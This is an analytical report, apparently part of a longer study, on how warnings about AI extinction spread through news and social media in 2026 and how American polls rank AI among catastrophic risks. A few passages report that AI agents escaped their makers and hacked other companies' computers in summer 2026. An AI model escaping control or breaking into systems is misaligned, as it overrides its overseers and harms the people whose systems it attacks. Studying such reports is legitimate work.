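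The accord addresses the distrust in the example of Alder and Birch, but not the race. Outside auditors, like Amodei's evaluators, could reassure each company about its rivals if the companies could see one another's audit findings. But the reported terms don't limit the pace of development or penalize a company that ignores them. The companies gave up very little by signing, so the six signatures are almost no evidence of who believes the warnings. A company would give better evidence by publishing an auditor's damaging report or delaying a profitable model because of one.

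On the same day, Trump signed the order renaming AI. As The Free Press Journal noted, the order stretches the word "superintelligence" to cover today's systems. This takes away a useful distinction for those who warn about extinction, who could previously say that present AI is mostly safe but superintelligence might kill everyone. Now that the government uses one word for both, a petition to prohibit superintelligence reads like a demand to ban software already in use, such as programs that sort mail.

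The change also makes reassurance easier. An official can truthfully say that super intelligence already helps doctors and that humanity has not gone extinct, because the term now covers programs the warning was never about. Polls will be harder to interpret, since one respondent may take "superintelligence" to mean a future machine and another a chatbot, and answers from before and after September 2026 may not be comparable. But the new name could alarm people instead of calming them. Someone who has heard for years that superintelligence might end the world may well become more worried on reading that the tax office uses it.

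## How the stories spread through news and social media

Most people hear about AI from news reports and social media rather than from stock prospectuses or executive orders. Editors, politicians and strangers choose which parts of a story to pass on. Until late 2024, news about AI's dangers mostly concerned harm that AI was already doing or helping people to do, and extinction was a minor theme. But in September 2026, a post accusing AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives got 169 million views in five days.

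### What counts of news articles show

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, came closest to measuring how much coverage each danger gets. They collected 31,252 articles about AI that English-language news sites in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 12,385 that reported some harm from AI and to sort the harms into seven categories. Its sorting mostly matched that of people who sorted a sample by hand.

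The table shows the share of American articles about AI's harms that mentioned each of four kinds of harm. An article could mention several. The last two columns cover only outlets that an independent fact-checking site rated as left or right, and exclude those nearer the centre.

| Kind of harm | All US outlets | Rated left | Rated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, social and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.7% | 25.7% |
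| Misuse, such as cyberattacks and disinformation | 31.1% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Extinction had no category of its own. It belongs mainly under failures of AI safety, mentioned in 20% of the American articles that reported harm, but that category also includes everyday faults such as chatbots with weak guardrails. Only about 40% of all the AI articles reported any harm, so safety failures of every kind probably appeared in about 8% of AI coverage, and extinction in less than that. Paywalls and dead links kept Allaham and colleagues from retrieving most of the articles they had identified, so the sample is missing much of the subscription press.

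Left-wing and right-wing outlets also covered different problems within the same category of harm. On discrimination, right-wing sites complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives, while left-wing sites reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of color. On AI safety, right-wing sites focused on extinction and loss of control, and left-wing sites on unreliable systems. Allaham and colleagues based the AI safety contrast on examples, not a count, but it suggests that an American's choice of news site may affect how often they encounter the extinction story.

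News coverage of AI also differs by region. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) asked two language models for the moral of each of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Morals about risk, greed, exploitation and bias were more common in the North American articles than in the others, and morals about prosperity and cooperation were less common. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral.

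Most of that gap seems to come from a gloomier style of journalism. It shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same overall tone, though that adjustment probably removes too much, since a warning about AI is partly what makes an article's tone negative. Their more convincing comparison used 4,000 articles that had turned up in the same search but weren't mainly about AI. In North America, about 41% of those were negative, compared with 33% of the articles about AI. North American newspapers were therefore gloomier about other subjects than about AI, and the warnings their readers see may not be reaching the rest of the world.

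Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for recurring topics in 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts by verified Twitter accounts up to April 2023. Existential risk was a topic on Twitter, where the words most closely associated with it included "destroy", "singularity" and "wipe out". The nearest equivalents in newspapers were science-fiction dystopias and campaigns against autonomous weapons. Other topics included cancer, surgery and space. Anthis and colleagues see such topics as building blocks that people combine to suit their interests, so an entrepreneur and a critic can use the same one for opposite purposes.

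They also did 57 interviews with people who work in AI, one of whom said of hearing a word like "catastrophic", "I switch off completely". Other listeners may keep only half the message. In an example from Anthis and colleagues, someone says that superintelligence is coming and therefore needs strict regulation. As the message spreads, it may shrink to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors and speeds up the work that the speaker wanted to slow down. They note that Sam Altman has said that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI development, was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. The interviews and topics can't show how often warnings get shortened in this way.

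None of these studies counted how many stories began with a company announcement or a named insider, but an older one did. In 2018, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford examined 760 articles from six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, and about 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. These figures predate ChatGPT, so they may be very different now. The three newer studies stop in 2024, before the book and petition of 2025 and before AI agents began breaking into other companies' computers.

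### The path of one resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked on pretraining, the stage in which an AI model acquires its basic abilities. He had spent most of three years at OpenAI and the last four months at Anthropic. Few people outside the companies knew of him, and he had been active on X only since January. According to Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, he wanted his resignation thread to go "a bit viral" and had written it in advance, revised it several times with a friend and asked about ten people to share it.

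On the evening of September 8, 2026, California time, Coxon posted a thread of seven messages from a park bench in San Francisco. In the first he wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Most news reports repeated the claim in his third message that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, noted that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, shared the thread with his 50,000 followers within ten minutes, and an interview with him on Joe Rogan's podcast came out the same day.

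Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied within hours that Coxon was right, and estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Most outlets dated this reply to September 9, but the journalist Ali (2026) reported it on Substack on the evening of September 8, California time. Other employees followed. Thelot collected statements from eight researchers besides Coxon, five of them at Anthropic or OpenAI. One of the five, Marcus Williams of OpenAI, put the risk at 70% unless regulators or companies act, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

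The thread also reached people with large followings outside AI. The Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devinden istifa etti, uyardı* listed the investor Bill Ackman, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and two political commentators among those who spread it. On September 9, Coxon explained his fears to Anderson Cooper on CNN, and Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said on the daytime talk show The View that he had read the whole thread. International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reported that Cruz recalled asking Musk how likely AI was to destroy humanity and being told "10-20%". The singer Sheryl Crow warned on Instagram that AI could "eliminate us in order to continue".

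The warning spread quickly in Washington partly because several politicians used it to promote bills they already supported. Representative Ted Lieu called the thread "exhibit number 739" for passing the AI Kill Switch bill. Representative Greg Casar declared an emergency and asked Congress to pass the ban on superintelligence that he and Bernie Sanders had proposed, according to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*.

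The view counts that reporters gave don't all cover the same thing. All of them are for Coxon's posts, not Hubinger's.

| When | Views | What the count covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within hours | Nearly 76 million | The thread | International Business Times Australia |
| First 24 hours | Over 90 million | The resignation message | Kleine Zeitung |
| By September 11 | Over 100 million | Coxon's posts together | Ghaffary |
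| September 13 | 169 million | The first post alone | paddo |
| September 16 | 171 million | The resignation message | Kleine Zeitung |

X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and one user can add several, so the first post's 171 million views came from far fewer people. Most of them did not visibly respond. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the post with X's own counters, which showed 791,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, or about one like for every 200 views and one repost for every 1,000.

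The count had almost stopped rising by September 13, when Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The interview therefore did little to spread the post, though it may have kept the subject in the news.

### Why this warning travelled further

Other researchers had resigned with much the same message and reached far fewer people. By paddo's count, Jan Leike's announcement in May 2024 got 6 million views and Mrinank Sharma's in February 2026 got about 1 million. Both were more senior than Coxon. Leike had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence, and Sharma had led a safety team at Anthropic. Being an insider may have been necessary for Coxon's warning to spread, but it can't explain why that warning reached more people than theirs.

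paddo thinks the replies explain it. Earlier resignations had met with silence from the company, but this time current employees, including the head of alignment science, publicly agreed. Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already believed once others have gone first. It closely resembles the reputational half of Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers on Thelot's list, even mentioned that his statement might "get me into (more) trouble". But paddo's explanation may have the order partly backwards. The thread was already spreading when many of the employees spoke up, and they may have done so because so many people were watching.

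Hubinger's figure of "more than 10%" made the story easy to retell because it fits in a headline and needs little translation. Greek and Turkish outlets used it in their headlines. But Coxon's thread contained no such figure, so Hubinger's can't account for the thread's first few million views. Musk and Amodei had earlier given estimates as high as 20% and 25% without attracting comparable attention.

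Coxon's personal sacrifice countered the suspicion that warnings are marketing. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he told Axios he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Most people who left earlier had waited until their shares vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, though Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI. Leaving so early also made him easier to dismiss. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied to the thread that Coxon had reached a very definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". That reply had about 20,000 views when Osterhout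 reproduced it so, as is usual with replies, few people who saw the warning can have seen the objection.

The summer's incidents are the best single explanation, because by September readers had just read about several AIs escaping their makers. Those incidents had not yet happened in February, when Sharma left the same company. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the book's first anniversary (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), described how agents at OpenAI started breaking loose in May and hacking other companies in July. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own systems had carried out hacks, and Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in by its Claude models the week Coxon resigned.

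In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which he thinks the incidents and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had since dried out. Lambert considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much real events affected the public. He describes the press coverage as opportunistic coordination and doubts that anyone involved expected the thread to spread so far.

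The evidence that "fear sells", as Lambert also says, is weaker than people often assume. A 2023 paper by Claire Robertson and colleagues analyzed thousands of experiments in which the website Upworthy had tried different headlines for the same story. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by about 2%. Words expressing sadness increased clicks, but words expressing fear slightly reduced them. People may behave differently when sharing posts than when clicking headlines, but an effect this small could hardly make one frightening resignation spread 28 times as far as another.

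### What the headlines left out

Hubinger followed his widely reported reply with a second post, writing that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reproduced both posts, and Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quoted them at length. Others reported only the first. The 10% figure is in the headlines of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* and TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*, and Tom's Hardware compares it with the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs. None of the three articles mentions that Hubinger thought present models posed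 little risk.

A reader of those three articles could easily conclude that the chatbots already on sale have a one in ten chance of killing everyone. The second post corrects that mistake, though it doesn't make Hubinger's forecast for the decade any less alarming. Reporters may have missed the second post because it was published separately, and the first made a complete and quotable story without it.

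The dates also changed as the story spread. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which was a little over four years away, while Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which would run to 2036. Ekonomist turned Coxon's deadline into "within 10 years", and TRT Haber made a similar mistake. The Free Press Journal's profile said Hubinger's estimate applied in the absence of stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, a condition he hadn't included in the post.

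CBS News and Tom's Hardware quoted Coxon on the danger but left out his optimism about coordination between companies. They also left out his suggestion that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. Anthis and colleagues described a similar loss, in which a prediction is repeated without its remedy. Such coverage could leave readers more frightened but no better informed about what anyone might do.

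### Launches and medical promises

Rescue stories depend less on leaks and resignations, because a space company announces a launch in advance, broadcasts it live and supplies the pictures. About 2.3 million people were watching SpaceX's YouTube stream at once when its Falcon Heavy rocket first flew in 2018. More than 8 million were watching the Indian space agency's stream when it landed a spacecraft near the Moon's south pole in 2023. Both figures count simultaneous viewers, so they can't be compared directly with 171 million views that built up over a week.

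People can watch a rocket launch without hearing the argument that settling space would save the species. In the Twitter posts that Anthis and colleagues analysed, the words closest to the topic of space were "Mars", "ocean", "moon", "earth" and "deep sea", which suggests people were thinking more about exploration than escape. Musk often adds the survival argument himself, but viewers can enjoy the launch and ignore it.

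Medical promises appear in the news more regularly. Piper and Pearman found that North American coverage of AI was generally more positive about health care than about politics or entertainment. In 2017, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz reported that over 30 years of New York Times coverage, hope for AI in health care had grown, but so had fear of losing control of AI. Stories about innovation were also more common in the Chinese, Indian and Middle Eastern outlets that Piper and Pearman studied, so rescue stories may be better received there.

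Hopeful stories also lose their qualifications, often before a reporter is involved. In 2014, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 health-related press releases from British universities with the research behind them and the news that followed. More than a third of the releases about animal research exaggerated what it meant for humans. When a release did this, 86% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 10% when it did not. Exaggerated releases were not clearly more likely to get coverage. Hubinger's case was different because he published the qualification himself and reporters left it out.

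No one seems to have compared the reach of extinction and rescue stories using the same measure. The evidence suggests that rescue stories spread more steadily, through product announcements, launches and health pages, while extinction warnings spread in bursts after alarming events. If so, a survey taken just after a burst could overstate the lasting influence of extinction stories.

### How a warning changes an audience

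*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) is a small study of whether Nate Soares's Harvard talk on March 11, 2026, changed the audience's minds, which view counts can't show. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 discussing counterarguments with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, before taking questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the same survey before and after.

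They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Most people gave the same answer both times, and the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the effect, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The table groups people by how much they said they had known about the subject before the event, and leaves out one person who had known nothing.

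| Earlier knowledge | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, which makes sense because the arguments were new to them. They also became more confident in their answers. The fall among the experts came from just two people, so it may mean nothing. Kestin and Soares asked about earlier knowledge only after the event, which could have distorted the pattern, because people who had just learned a lot might have decided that they hadn't known much before.

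The event had less room to affect how respondents prioritized AI risk, because 93% already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. Afterwards only about two more people agreed, though the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Respondents did not have to rank AI against pandemics or nuclear war, and the survey did not measure how worried they were. It therefore provides evidence about how likely they thought the risk was, but little about their concern and almost none about whether AI displaces concern about other risks.

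The results may not hold for the public. The audience had chosen to attend, and even before the talk they put the risk far above 5%, the median answer AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so some people may have felt pressure to agree with him out of politeness, although their answers were anonymous. Forty others filled in only the first survey, and they may have been less persuaded than those who stayed to the end. The study also had no comparison group that heard a different talk.

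A post on X gives people far less to consider than an hour of argument and discussion does, so Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with short news texts, which shifted beliefs only modestly, are probably a better guide to the effect of one post. But Coxon's thread must have reached many people who had never thought about the subject, and in the Harvard audience such people raised their estimates the most. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience again immediately after the event but not in the following weeks, so it is unclear whether the newcomers kept their higher estimates after hearing from someone who disagreed.

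## How the public ranks AI among catastrophic risks

The people who came to hear Nate Soares at Harvard were unusually worried about AI. Two polls of the wider American public asked different questions about AI and extinction, and their results can seem to contradict each other. In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, YouGov had 1,000 Americans rate nine possible causes of human extinction one at a time, and 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause it. Ten days later Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had 2,444 people pick the most likely cause. About 4% picked AI, while 42% picked nuclear war.

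Both results can be right because the surveys asked different questions. YouGov measured how likely people think AI is to end humanity, while Rethink Priorities had people rank the dangers by likelihood. Someone who thinks AI could well end humanity, but that nuclear war is slightly more likely to, would be among YouGov's 44% but not Rethink Priorities' 4%. Rethink Priorities did not ask which danger governments should deal with first.

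### How the question affects the ranking

When people can choose several causes, the result falls in between. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August survey of 1,128 American citizens, let people choose up to three causes of extinction, and 16% included AI.

| What people did | AI | Nuclear war or weapons | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the single most likely cause (Rethink Priorities, 2023) | 4% | 42% | Last of 5 |
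| Picked up to three likely causes (YouGov, 2025) | 16% | 55% | 5th of 11 |
| Rated the cause at least somewhat likely (YouGov, 2023) | 44% | 70% | 7th of 9 |
| Were at least somewhat concerned about it (YouGov, 2023) | 46% | 66% | 5th of 9 |

The public ranks AI higher by concern than by likelihood. The opposite is true of an act of God, which 62% thought at least somewhat likely to end humanity but only 42% were concerned about. This may be because many believers expect something better to follow.

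YouGov set no time limit, so someone who expected machines to replace humanity in 10,000 years could truthfully answer "somewhat likely". When Rethink Priorities set time limits, 22% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 50 years, and 9% thought so within ten. The answer scales differed too, so the time limits may not explain the whole drop.

Rethink Priorities also pointed out that being "concerned" about an event can mean thinking it probable, thinking it would be terrible, or feeling anxious about it. To measure anxiety more directly, it asked how much people worried in their daily lives about any negative effects of AI, and 72% answered only a little or not at all. The 46% in YouGov's poll is therefore not a measure of how many people are frightened.

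Naming a danger can also create some of the concern that a poll records. Before YouGov mentioned any cause, 43% of people were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about extinction by nuclear weapons is concerned about extinction. The availability heuristic predicts this mistake, because a named cause is easier to imagine. A poll that asks only about AI can therefore raise concern about AI without doing the same for other dangers.

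Other changes of wording make little difference. Earlier that April, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults about extinction by AI just after mentioning technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics objected that this could bias the answers. The later poll mentioned the warning only after the question and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. In both polls, 46% of respondents were concerned.

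How a pollster describes AI may matter more. In early 2023, Monmouth University described it as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of Americans expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities got 48%. It suspected that Monmouth's description had made people imagine hostile machines, but its own question also had more answer options, so fewer people chose the middle one.

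People might also hide their views for fear of sounding foolish, as Kuran and Sunstein's theory of availability cascades assumes. Rethink Priorities checked for this by asking people to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, while 9% thought so themselves. These figures suggest that people were hiding little alarm, if any, in 2023.

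### AI's place on the lists of 2025

Surveys that let people choose only a few causes are the best guide to AI's rank. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 16% of people chose AI, placing it fifth behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Six weeks later, when 1,101 Americans chose from the same list in YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), 12% chose AI and it fell to seventh, with volcanoes and a religious apocalypse also ahead of it.

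*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out between the two surveys, but its early success did not visibly raise AI's rank. The four-point fall probably means little. It is about the largest difference that chance would normally produce between samples of this size, and the later questionnaire began with ten questions about God, the Bible and the end of the world, which may have led people to think of causes other than AI.

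Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose AI in August, by 18% to 12%, but not necessarily because they feared it more. While 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, only 12% of Republicans did, so Republicans had more choices left for other risks. Rethink Priorities found a similar pattern in 2023, when about 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats named AI as the most likely cause. AI could therefore rise on such a list because fewer people worried about the climate.

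Younger adults were also more likely to choose AI. In August 2025, 21% of those under 30 did so, compared with 11% of those aged 65 or over. In 2023, 60% of the young were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of the old. Concern was also higher among people who used AI tools at least somewhat often (63%) than among those who never used them (37%). Some of that gap probably comes from age, because younger people use the tools more.

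Both lists predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' computers, so AI may well rank higher now.

### The split between liberals and conservatives

Surveys that repeat the same question about AI over many years are rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out, and comparing answers to different questions can create a false trend. In early 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The 32-point difference is not reliable evidence that concern rose over that half year, because the questions differed. Quinnipiac named AI, while YouGov did not, and it asked about a threat to survival,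 which is less severe than the end of the human race.

Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about AI ending the human race. The share at least somewhat concerned was 46% in April of that year and 43% in November, according to YouGov (2023). YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that by September 2026 the share had risen among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61%, but had barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

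This comparison has no data between 2023 and September 2026, so it can't show when liberals changed their minds. Other repeated questions help to date the change, although none mentions extinction. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives yearly results on whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Quinnipiac has asked since April 2025 whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported the results from that spring. Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have asked about AI's effect on society since March 2026, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported the September results.

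| View | Earlier | Last result before the September warnings | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew Research Center) | 52% (2023) | 52% (June 2026) | |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | | 61% |
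| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | | 44% |

In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI changed most between 2022 and 2023, when it rose from 38% to 52%. ChatGPT had come out about two weeks before the 2022 survey, and most people got to know it between the two surveys. The overall share has hardly moved since, but concern rose among liberal Democrats from 45% in 2023 to 63% in June 2026 and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Pew published the 2026 results on September 16, during the alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation, but had interviewed people three months earlier.

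The 18-point rise among liberal Democrats in Pew's polling is close to the 19-point rise among liberals in YouGov's. If fear of extinction grew along with general concern about AI, most of the increase probably happened before September.

The pattern among conservatives is harder to explain, because they became much less concerned about AI in daily life but no less concerned that it might end humanity. They may always have regarded the two as separate questions, or their fear of extinction may have fallen with their other concerns and then recovered when the AI agents escaped and the warnings came. YouGov's 2023 result doesn't show which explanation is right.

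The split may partly reflect people following their party's leaders. In Pew's surveys, Republicans were 9 points more concerned than Democrats in 2024, the two were about level in 2025, and Democrats were 7 points ahead in 2026. A Republican president who favours fast AI development took office during that time. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but other causes, such as fear of losing jobs, could also explain the shift. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while among Republicans it stayed near 70%.

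Another reason may be that conservatives distrust the people giving the warnings. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, told people that they should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Warnings from company leaders could therefore widen the gap even if everyone heard the same ones.

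### What the September warnings changed

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people that ended on September 20, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society was only three points higher than in August, which could be chance. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share who saw AI as harmful in daily life was two points lower than in March, after rising by 11 points in the year before. General pessimism about AI had therefore grown mostly before Coxon resigned, and the weeks of alarm added little to it.

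The warnings could still have raised fear of extinction in particular. Showing this would require poll results for the same question about extinction, asked shortly before September 8 and again shortly after. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry during a week of warnings, but the rise could also be part of a longer trend.

Three polls from the following weeks used different wording. For Politico, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults online, from September 13 to 15, how great the risk was that AI would destroy humanity. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* reported the full results: 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a serious risk, 26% a moderate one, 15% a very small one and 7% none, while 15% didn't know.

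The 63% in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) is the sum of the top three answers. But people who see a moderate risk may not be afraid, and without them the figure would be 37%. The summary above The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) distorted the result further by reporting that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", an answer that only 26% had chosen.

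Trump's and Kamala Harris's 2024 voters were closer together in this poll than liberals and conservatives were in YouGov's. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain. They differed mainly on the next answer, a significant risk, which 26% of Harris's voters and 17% of Trump's chose. Party may matter less among people who are nearly sure of disaster than among those still weighing it up. Some of the difference between the two polls may also come from how they divided people, since voting for a candidate is a looser test of politics than calling oneself a liberal.

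About half of respondents thought that AI company leaders sincerely believe their warnings, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. But in Quinnipiac's poll two weeks later, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% of respondents were very concerned about human survival and 35% were somewhat concerned, for a total of 73%. The question was about whether future systems "could potentially" threaten survival, which is easy to agree with. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same order in mid-September. The extinction story that most researchers tell, in which a machine escapes human control, thus frightens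 many Americans but isn't their main fear about AI.

In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", compared with half of Republicans. Roughly eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many thought the same of protecting workers. Respondents did not have to choose between these two goals, so the results don't show which they would favour if both needed the same money. The pollsters did not report a question about extinction.

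Support for action on AI doesn't seem to depend much on fear of catastrophe. Engagious found that people backed six AI policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The proposals included a "kill switch" for use in a crisis and more say for citizens over data centres, and someone could favour these because of electricity bills or distrust of large companies. Majority support for restricting AI is therefore poor evidence that most people fear extinction.

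### Why so few people put AI first

The magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of those polled thought extinction from AI was likely but did not name AI as a top issue.

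By these numbers, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and listed AI, or about 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, between 5% and 6% listed AI, presumably because of concerns such as jobs or data centres. Since the published figures are rounded, the two groups may not differ at all. Voters who believed that AI would probably end the human race seem to have been hardly any more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue.

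The headline's "don't care" is unfair to these voters. A father allowed to name only two issues may choose the cost of living and health care and still care a good deal about whether his children survive. But the result is hard to explain if people rank issues by how terrible and how likely the outcomes are.

Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, thinks that a danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. He compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular in the United States, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court ended it. The poll contained a small sign of this effect, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two that already use AI most. If Jain is right, a visible disaster would move AI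 up the list much faster than more warnings would.

Rethink Priorities' 2023 results support this view. People who expected AI to do more harm than good were much more likely to worry about it in daily life, while expecting extinction was less strongly linked to worry. Rethink Priorities suggested that job losses are easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and that people feel they can do something about job losses. It also noted another possible explanation, that a question about good and harm covers every complaint about AI, including fear of extinction.

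Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press in October, fits both explanations. His greatest concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which he could picture running on the motorway day and night. When he talked about killer robots, he mentioned *The Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Voters may also leave AI off their lists because it doesn't help them choose between candidates. In the October poll, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling it. A voter who expects both parties to do equally little about extinction has reason to vote on other issues, even if the prospect of extinction is frightening. That could change if the parties take opposite sides, which they might, given the growing gap between liberals and conservatives.

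The Argument's poll came before the worst of the summer's incidents and the September warnings, so the 6% may be out of date. Repeating its question would be a better test of whether the warnings changed priorities than the polls that asked whether people were concerned.

### How likely extinction would have to be

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) studied the gap between fear and priority more directly in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. They ran five studies between July 2022 and March 2024, four in the United States and one in China. They asked about extinction from any cause, with AI as one of several examples, so the results apply to AI only indirectly.

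They first ruled out the simple explanations that people don't mind extinction, think nothing could prevent it, or think it too unlikely to matter. About two-thirds or more in each of the three surveys thought it would be bad if humanity died out within a century, and fewer than one in ten thought it would be good. Of the 185 Americans in the first survey, 92% believed humanity could at least slightly reduce the risk. The median American estimate of the chance of extinction within a century was 5%, close to the 6% median among experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament. The median among 143 Chinese participants was 15%, though a difference that size could have arisen by chance.

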